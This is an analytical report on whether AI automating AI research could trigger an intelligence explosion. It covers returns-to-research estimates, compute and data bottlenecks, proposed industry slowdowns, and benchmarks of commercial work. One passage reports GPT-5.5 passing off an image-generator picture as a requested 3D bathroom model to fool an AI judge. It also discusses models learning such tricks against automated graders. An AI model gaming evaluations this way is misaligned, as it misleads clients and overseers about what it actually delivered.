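The 17-month estimate depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of discovery. The standard model sets λ at 1 or below because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. This is still very fast, so the larger uncertainty is whether r is above 1.

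The true value of r could well be lower than the estimates suggest. Compute was growing quickly during the years they cover, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Counting published authors is also a crude measure of research effort and could bias the result either way.

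### The case for a software explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, two of the same co-authors, had set out the argument more fully in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen if AI could do all AI research but the stock of chips stopped growing.

Their toy example begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the work required triples each time, while the number of researchers only doubles.

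Now suppose the work required grows by only half each time, from two papers to three and then to four and a half. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, the times would add up to eight months and efficiency would become infinite, but in reality some limit would intervene first. If the work required doubled each time, every doubling of efficiency would take equally long, which corresponds to r = 1. The slowing example has an r of about 0.6, and the accelerating one about 1.7.

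Forethought's evidence on r comes from earlier estimates by Epoch AI: 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning to play games from limited data, and 0.8 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson raise the range to between 1 and 4, because these estimates miss improvements made after training and new abilities that do not show up as efficiency. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes values below and above 1.

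Progress could slow and still be fast by ordinary standards. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would improve about 30-fold in ten months, which the report compares to the current annual improvement from software and hardware together.

The main objection is that new algorithms may depend on growing compute. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* considers a software explosion more likely than not to accelerate after full automation. According to the paper, if software improvements alone are too weak, AI that also improves chips and their production could still drive an explosion, though with longer delays.

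A loop above the threshold may still not explode within months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the usual equations have every improvement feed back immediately. In practice, somebody has to build and deploy a new model before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time and proves that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. In Forethought's accelerating example, the eleventh doubling takes just over three days. If a generation always takes at least a month, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot follow that curve.

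### Why cheaper AI researchers are not enough

In most of these models, more AI researchers can substitute for better ones. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Research needs all its tasks done, so if only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do still hold it back. Greater capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough, which requires each to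 have returns to research effort above 1.

The returns are about 1.07 for efficiency, where the amount of work AI does with the same compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The returns for capability are 3.45. To get the capability figure, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the mix of task lengths in its tests to calculate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

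Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how far published estimates disagree. Efficiency was the weaker return in 80% of draws, which is a more robust result. Better data on efficiency alone would remove about 45% of the uncertainty over whether progress accelerates.

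The capability figure is less secure if length isn't what makes research tasks hard. A senior researcher may need only a minute to choose the more promising of two ideas, yet that choice could be harder for AI than a week of programming. Still, the calculation assumes that the horizon doubles every 131 days, and with everything else unchanged, the returns would stay above 1 until the doubling time reached about 450 days.

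The efficiency figure has no such margin. It also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments, so a shortage of experiments could stop the acceleration even if both of Tadepalli's conditions held.

### The case for diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that impressive AI results turn into much smaller gains in research, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

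Naam refers to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which the loop falls short of sustaining itself by less than a factor of two. Much of the gap between this estimate and Naam's could come from e. If the loop is five to ten times too weak, as Naam estimates, and r and c keep the values in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, then 16 ECI points made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. This is far below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll but close to Kwa's 1.8. So a reader who distrusts researchers' self-reports will end up near Naam's position without changing anything else in the model.

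There are good reasons to expect diminishing returns. Some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, can happen only once. AI may also improve only part of the process, in which case Amdahl's law limits the gain. If training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one, efficiency can at most double. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI learned to improve the other part too.

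But these arguments do not by themselves show that the loop is too weak. The estimates of r already reflect how much harder ideas became to find in the past, and most are still above 1. For the loop to be too weak, diminishing returns would have to become steeper than they have been, or growing compute would have to account for much of the estimated r. Naam's figure describes the current loop, in which people do much of the work, so even if it is right today, it could be wrong within a few years if automation raises e.

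As part of his case, Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, but in November METR reported that Anthropic's progress had about doubled. He responds to such evidence by arguing that benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside companies with the length that benchmark scores would predict. At an 80% success rate, the predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

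Naam's more important finding is that the gap is widening. A constant gap would be weak evidence about acceleration, because the loop depends on how fast AI improves at research, not on its current level. From June to October, the length of the work tasks OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the pattern continues, Tadepalli's figure for capability is too high and e may be rising more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

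### Does a doubled pace change the answer?

METR's finding is consistent with the calibration, even though a loop too weak to sustain an acceleration appears to have produced one. The condition is whether the loop could sustain an acceleration if staff and compute stopped growing, and both are still growing. Staff at the leading companies has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

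While those inputs grow, even a weak loop can raise the pace of progress considerably. Suppose new staff and chips increase research effort by 10%. With r at 1, efficiency eventually rises by 10% too. At a loop strength of 0.56, that gain adds another 5.6% to research effort, then 3.2%, and so on, for a total increase of about 23%. The loop multiplies the original 10% by about 2.3, so if staff and chips kept growing at the old rate, progress could settle at about 2.3 times its old pace even though the loop would not sustain itself.

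A doubling is therefore about what the calibration predicts, though the inputs are so rough that the close match is partly luck. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but this explanation requires only the growth already under way. The finding also fits a loop that has crossed the threshold, in which case the pace would keep rising.

The doubling may still mean that e is higher than 0.09. The fourfold gain in the calibration came from a poll in March, and Anthropic's staff had better models by October. Calculating a new value would require knowing how much AI raised research effort and how many ECI points that increase took. METR's evidence on algorithmic progress would help with the first, but it is among the material Anthropic removed.

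Businesses may not be able to tell a strong loop from a weak one for some time. If the loop is weak, the extra speed lasts only as long as AI companies can keep adding people and chips.

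## What could stall the loop inside an AI company?

A feedback loop that looks strong enough in theory could still stall if AI researchers had to wait for something AI cannot speed up. They might run short of compute for experiments, depend on people's judgement, use up the easy improvements, or wait months for each new model to finish training. METR saw no such obstacle at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, but people still directed the research there, and the company was still adding chips. Once AI does most of the research, a shortage of compute for experiments looks like the most serious threat, but measurements of it contradict each other.

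### Experiments need compute

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually tests it by training small models with and without the change. A company that automated its research might gain millions of automated researchers but no extra chips for their experiments. The new researchers would still be useful if careful thought could replace some of the experiments, but otherwise they would mostly be waiting for chips.

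Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers and compute matter equally at first, and the number of researchers then rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 2.6, research effort rises about 35-fold. If σ is 0.5, it roughly doubles, which is the most that adding researchers could achieve. If σ is zero, it does not rise at all.

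*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This implies a σ of about 2.6, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

The result reverses if experiments have to grow with the models. A method that helps a tiny model may do nothing for a huge one, so a company may learn little unless it experiments on models close in size to its best one. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the best models grew so quickly, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them. Under this assumption, σ is about zero, and extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

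Better algorithms would not solve the problem. Eth and Davidson expect them to reduce the compute each experiment needs, but the company would also use them to build a better frontier model, and the experiments would have to grow with it. The same chips could then run no more experiments than before. An explosion would require improvements to become easier to find as algorithms got better, and in that case a fixed team of people could have started an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

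Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and almost no figures for research compute. They assumed that research always used a third as much compute as training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, but the pessimistic estimate depends on how that number changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, which would mean experiments used nine times as much compute as training.

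Companies could get round the limit by learning more from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a company could run a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and that further research could plausibly improve this. But a single improvement would not be enough, because AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as the models grew.

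Anthropic's recent pace is evidence against the most pessimistic view. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that progress roughly doubled even though growth had accelerated only in research labour, not in compute. If σ were close to zero, the extra labour would have made little difference. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, which he always considered the most plausible version of the objection. In the example with σ at 0.5, extra researchers can double research effort before they stop helping, so a company could speed up considerably before it noticed the limit.

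Compute may also limit how much a good idea is worth. An earlier study found that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find out where these gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, even when they included other published estimates.

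Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help large models more than small ones. One was replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as the target performance rose. Extrapolated to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, the advantage reaches about 350-fold. That is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

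If future algorithms follow this pattern, a company with a fixed stock of chips could not get their full benefit. It might not even discover them, since an idea that would greatly improve a large model can show little benefit in a small one.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models, but suggest this may be because companies expected to have more compute every year. A company whose compute had stopped growing would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, supports this. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.4 minutes in early 2026, with no increase in the size of the task. Some of that gain came from running the chips more efficiently, a kind of gain that Gundlach and colleagues did not count. Even so, a fixed supply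 of compute seems more likely to slow algorithmic progress than to stop it.

### People still choose problems and judge results

At present, human judgement probably limits the loop more than compute does. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added tasks that require judgement to their tests of AI models. One task was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

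Companies have made models good at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. It is hard to train a model this way to choose research directions, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good, and even then people may disagree.

The evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work, and an automated system has produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

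Narayanan's distinction between delegating tasks and automating a whole process applies to research too. For example, a researcher might ask agents to write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results. The researcher still has to notice when a result looks too good to be true, decide which surprises to follow up, and abandon the project if it leads nowhere. AI could do every delegated task without being able to replace the researcher. By Anthropic's own count, Claude does a growing share of research with only high-level supervision, so models may be taking over some of the researcher's remaining work.

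Lambert expects this kind of friction to make progress look more linear than exponential. He argues that agents do well when they have a single number to improve, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. In the later stages of training, he says, over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. A model with a better test score may also be no more useful to its users.

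Lambert also doubts that a company can use thousands of agents at once. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 good tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions, so adding more produces a lot of repetition. Compute is scarce too, so the company's leaders still have to decide which projects get it, though Lambert regards this as a small source of friction.

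If models learned to set tasks for other models, the shortage of good tasks would disappear, but the repetition might remain. METR's finding of a doubled pace is consistent with the view of Lambert, who expected 2026 to bring a large step forward as companies applied AI throughout their work. His forecast would be wrong if the pace kept rising after that.

One reply is that most progress comes from incremental work, which takes more patience than brilliance. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, one of the most original contributions was Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's parameters during training. It cut training time by 21%, and developers have since used it for models with up to a trillion parameters. Yet Muon accounts for only about 7% of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale so that equal percentage gains count equally. The rest came from dozens of other records,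 many of which applied known techniques from elsewhere.

Over longer periods, rare breakthroughs seem to matter more. On the same kind of scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. AI that could do only incremental research would still greatly speed up progress for a while. But if continued acceleration needs another invention as important as the transformer, people may have to find it.

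### Easy gains run out

AI agents may find the simple improvements quickly and then get stuck. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. Agents pick quickly but can reach only the lower branches. If these hold a share λ of the apples, the share still on the tree is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

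Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are their picking speeds. The term before the plus sign covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the term after it covers the high ones, which only people can reach. If λ is 0.4, agents working alone will leave at least 60% of the apples, however much the company spends on agents.

In this model of the feedback loop, running an agent twice does not produce twice the gain, because the first run has already found the easy improvements. The best strategy is therefore to use agents first and go back to people when the agents' returns fall too low. Each new AI model produces a jump in progress, after which research continues at its old pace. In most other models of the loop, better AI makes research permanently faster.

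The loop can still sustain itself if the improvements found by one generation of agents enable the next to find harder ones. Cunningham and Shetty's condition is that each doubling of the agents' time horizon has to produce enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. Whether that happens depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach. If there are few, the agents stop until people find something new.

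Early experiments are consistent with this. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes, kept about 20, and made training 11% faster. Karpathy said the gains were real and that he had missed them himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. Two of the first AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun used standard programming methods and each saved only about 1%.

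METR (2026) then tried to measure where agents get stuck. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become better value than an agent working alone. From interviews with two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but their expenditure horizons were at most about $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random variation in training times.

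The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts the human effort that had gone into the contest at roughly $250,000, so a budget of $3,000 is tiny by comparison. METR concluded that agents working alone had not dramatically changed progress on the task. But its test did not cover people working with agents, which is how companies do most of their research. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the cost was compute for experiments rather than the agents' thinking, partly because METR let the agents use the chips freely.

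Newer models get much further. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on the related task of improving the method that adjusts a model's parameters. Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, and Fable 5 closed 82%, but no model beat the record.

Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap in the first day and needed almost eight more days to close the next 41%. Its returns fell steeply, as the apple-picking model predicts, but it kept improving. Because the contest is public, some of the models may have seen good solutions during training, which would inflate their results. Still, the improvement from one model to the next suggests that agents are becoming able to find harder improvements quite quickly. The measurements do not show whether each generation's discoveries are enough to produce the next, because people and additional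 compute also helped build the newer models.

Some parts of AI development probably have more easy improvements left than others. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at finding better ways to instruct a finished model or connect it to tools, because they can test each idea cheaply. They expect slower gains in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, because finding out whether an idea works at full scale is so expensive.

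### Training runs take months

Even perfect AI researchers would have to wait for their models to train. A training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Suppose that for each new model, a company spends three months on research and another three on training. If AI made the research instantaneous, a new model would still take three months, so the company could only double its pace.

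Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model. After pre-training, they train it further to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. They can repeat this post-training many times without redoing the pre-training, and use each improved version to help develop the next. If each update took two weeks, the company could complete six in the time of one three-month pre-training run.

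These updates can be substantial. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Companies made that shift mainly through post-training. But reasoning models use more compute when they run, which leaves less for other work.

More efficient algorithms can also shorten training. If efficiency triples, a company can train a model as good as its last one in one month instead of three, but it gives up the better model it could have trained in the full three months. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has direct evidence on how much training time slows progress, or on how much these workarounds can help. Training time seems more likely to limit how fast progress accelerates than to prevent acceleration, unless post-training improvements run out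 and every further gain requires a new model.

### Companies could slow down on purpose

AI companies might also decide to hold back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. METR estimates that Anthropic was still moving at about twice its earlier pace in October. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to its competitors, which makes it harder for any one company to act on such a call.

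OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal on 30 November. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

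An agreement like this needs a measure of capability that every company accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and calculating them takes little compute.

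Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That is a serious weakness in a limit meant to restrain the feedback loop, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text.

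The limits would also have to cover unreleased models. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their new models internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their algorithms are improving.

The companies have only proposed a voluntary slowdown, so it is not yet a reason to expect slower progress. If they did agree on limits, businesses might lose less than the laboratories would, because the OpenAI proposal concerns abilities beyond the human level, which most office work does not need.

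## Would faster AI research improve AI at ordinary commercial work?

Faster AI research would probably improve AI at ordinary office work, but less quickly than at programming and mathematics. AI is already improving at some paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. The best agent completed 2.5% of them when the test was released and 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But AI research could accelerate without improving AI at commercial work, and AI companies lack much of the data their models would need to learn it.

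### Narrow and broad capabilities

An automated AI researcher does not have to calm an angry customer or work out whether a supplier is bluffing. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the condition for algorithms to keep improving faster and faster therefore involves only narrow capabilities (C₁), not broad ones (C₂):

E = ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, and ε(X, Y) is the percentage change in X when Y rises by 1%. The first term is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. The product after it is the extra help from AI researchers that have become better at the search. The formula restates the earlier acceleration condition.

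Broad capabilities accelerate only if a stricter condition holds:

E + s > 1, where s = d log ε(C₂, A) / d log A

The new term, s, measures whether algorithmic progress is becoming more or less useful for ordinary work. If s is zero, office skills accelerate together with research skills. If s is negative, each gain in efficiency does less for office work than the last.

If E is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency makes efficiency grow about 15% faster. If the same doubling makes further gains 10% less useful for office work, progress at office work still speeds up slightly, since 1.15 × 0.9 is a little above 1. If it makes them 20% less useful, AI keeps getting better at office work, but at a falling rate, even though research is accelerating.

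Nobody has measured s for commercial work. Cunningham and colleagues think the equivalent figure for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is close to zero, because ECI scores have risen by about the same amount each time training compute was multiplied by a given factor. But progress on the ECI's benchmarks may not carry over to commercial work such as selling insurance.

The economists also admit that their clean division is a simplification. A narrow acceleration would plausibly include much of programming and mathematics, so software firms would benefit early. It might also produce new materials through computational chemistry, while messier work improved slowly.

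### Why checkable work improves first

AI learns fastest where it can try something, find out at once whether it worked, and try again. Anthropic's test of how fast a model can make training code run is close to ideal for this, because the score comes from timing the code. If each attempt takes ten minutes, one agent can make about 1,000 attempts in a week, and a hundred agents can make 100,000.

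A sales strategy might take six months to affect revenue, so a firm could learn from only two attempts a year. Even then, it may not know whether sales rose because of the strategy or because a competitor raised its prices. In a legal negotiation, the parties may never find out whether a firmer opening offer would have won better terms.

AI can also produce its own training material for work that can be checked. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that a model can write many mathematics problems, and the company can train the next model on the ones whose answers are verified. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. It needed no human games because the rules of chess determine who has won.

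In commercial work, a correct answer can still omit something the client needs to know. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tax work, includes a client, Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but did not mention that she would lose it if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. A program that compared the agent's answer with the right one would have given it full marks, but a good accountant would have warned her without being asked.

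Surge AI sells training data, so it has an interest in showing what models still get wrong. Even so, the example shows how hard it is to write down in advance everything a good answer should contain.

### The data AI companies do not have

Much of the data used to train AI models comes from the internet, and projections suggest that AI companies will run short of new text there after 2028. A larger problem for commercial work is that the internet contains few records of people doing it.

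Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, makes this argument in detail in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He points out that for most tasks the internet has descriptions, commentary and advice, but not the steps somebody took to do them. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, since published code is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, getting AI to program as well as it does now would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks AI is in that position for most other jobs.

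Better algorithms could help models learn more from the same data, but researchers disagree about how much past improvements have done this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found most algorithmic progress makes data go further, so data need not become a bottleneck. They also cite an argument that most of what looks like algorithmic progress is really better data. Reed takes the second view and adds that no algorithm can learn from records that do not exist.

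AI companies can create some of the missing data with simulated workplaces. They might give a model a mailbox, a set of accounts and a list of tasks, let it practise thousands of times, and reward good results. Reed cites the company Mechanize, which says one engineer spends a week building each such environment to correct one known failure in a leading model.

AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer. Even if the week of an engineer's time needed to build each environment cost $20,000, $1 billion would pay for 50,000 environments. Expertise may be scarcer than money. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on human experts and that rushing it would "just produce slop".

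AI could eventually build many of the training environments itself. Cunningham and colleagues think producing them may be easier to automate than producing the data for a model's initial training, where filtering out bad text seems to give only a one-time gain. But an AI that builds a simulated insurance office has to know how a real one works, including its unwritten rules.

The firms own the best records of that. An insurer may have years of claims files that show what the customer wrote, what the handler decided, and whether the decision survived an appeal. Reed thinks the owners of such data have far more power than they realise, because AI companies will have to persuade them to share it. An AI company could instead enter an industry itself and collect its own records, but that would take time and a lot of money.

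Even full access might not produce quick results. Reed told Transformer that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, it would take months to gather enough data to begin. He expects that the first attempt to train an AI on the data would fail, and that such delays could add several years.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people target it. He argues that automated researchers cut off from the economy would improve whatever they could measure. Suppose they want the next model to be better at running restaurants. They write a test of restaurant management and change the model until its score rises. Without opening a restaurant, they cannot tell whether the model has learned to run one or only to pass the test.

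This already happens in programming, where work is comparatively easy to check. Reed cites evidence that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a popular programming test.

The Remote Labor Index provides stronger evidence, because it covers a wide range of commercial work. People normally judge the projects, but the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched their verdicts on earlier models, whose work they had accepted 3.3% of the time. On newer models, the judge was far too generous:

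| Model | Projects accepted by people | Projects accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

A laboratory that relied on this judge would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was more than five times as good as the earlier models, when it was about twice as good. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was malformed, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and look around to catch this, which is the kind of work that AI agents are still bad at.

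However, the judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Automated researchers could use a judge like this to compare two versions of a model, and ask people to check a sample of the work from time to time. This would be slower than research without people, but the researchers would still have evidence of which version was better. But a model trained to score well with the judge might learn many more tricks like the fake picture, which would make the rankings unreliable too.

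Reed also makes a more speculative argument, which he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some information does not exist until people act. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until they can buy it, so no simulation can supply the answer, however intelligent its designer.

This is a good reason to doubt that an isolated AI could become superhuman at business, but it matters less for ordinary jobs. Firms employ sales managers who do not know what customers will pay, and to do the same job, an AI only has to cope with that uncertainty as well as they do. AI companies are also not isolated from the economy, since they sell their models to businesses and can learn from what goes wrong.

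### Could AI learn on the job?

The best reply to the data argument is that people learn most jobs without a huge dataset. A new claims handler might become useful after a few months and several hundred files. If an AI could learn as efficiently, an insurer would already have enough data to train it.

Current models mostly cannot do this. Their parameters stay fixed after training, so a correction on Monday helps on Tuesday only if somebody saves it as a note and the model uses the note properly. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow AI researcher could discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates the model's parameters as the model works. Such a discovery would raise s, because it would improve AI at almost every job.

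Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks such a discovery would probably come quickly once AI did the research. He told Transformer that human learning shows it is possible. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more. Davidson also argues that an AI that could quickly learn law, computer games and how to predict drug discoveries would probably have found a general way to learn. It might then need only a small sample of human work to confirm that the method worked in other fields.

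Reed doubts that automated researchers could recognise a good learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Automated researchers could partly solve this problem by excluding some fields from a model's training and then measuring how fast the model learned them. This would test the model's ability to learn rather than its stored knowledge, and it would work for any field with good digital records. The test would be less convincing for work that depends on personal relationships or physical conditions, because a simulation might leave out what makes the job difficult.

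Self-driving cars show how slowly AI can improve when it has to learn in the physical world. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor note that developers of these cars used a method similar to AlphaZero's, in which the system improves through its own practice. AlphaZero took hours, but self-driving cars took decades because safety and practical constraints limited how quickly each version could learn from the road. AI should learn office work faster than driving, since mistakes are usually easier to reverse, but firms still won't let a model practise freely on their customers.

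Dwarkesh Patel also suspected that AI would need "mind-stretching amounts" of examples from human experts in every field. His later forecast that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030 can only come true if AI stops needing so many examples or companies supply them very quickly. According to Transformer, both camps agree that AI will need new methods. Optimists expect them soon after AI takes over the research, while sceptics think they could take five years, 20 years or longer. This may be the most important disagreement for a projection about the next few years.

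### Tests of paid professional work

The Remote Labor Index is evidence that AI's gains extend beyond research and programming to other paid work. It contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's finished work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it.

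The best AI agent successfully completed 6 of the 240 projects when the test came out in October 2025, and Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 38 in July 2026. Some of the improvement came from better tools. The Center for AI Safety let the newer models operate design software directly, added a second AI to criticise drafts, and allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. Firms can use the same tools, so they can benefit from that part of the gain too, but the increase from 6 to 38 overstates how much the models themselves improved.

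Fable 5 still failed on more than four in five projects. In programming, longer tasks are usually harder for AI, but Fable 5 did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. We therefore cannot predict when AI will be able to do most freelance work by extending the trend in time horizons.

AI scores much higher on OpenAI's GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. An expert compares the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, according to Epoch AI. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range of jobs* gives an early score of 13.7% for GPT-4o, counting wins and ties. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025.

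EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra. More recent scores come from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which uses OpenAI's tasks but compares models with each other instead of with people. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September, led with 1866 points. Fable 5.2, released in November, had 1830, but the difference was within the margin of error. Either the tasks have become too easy to separate the best models, or the newest gains are in other kinds of work.

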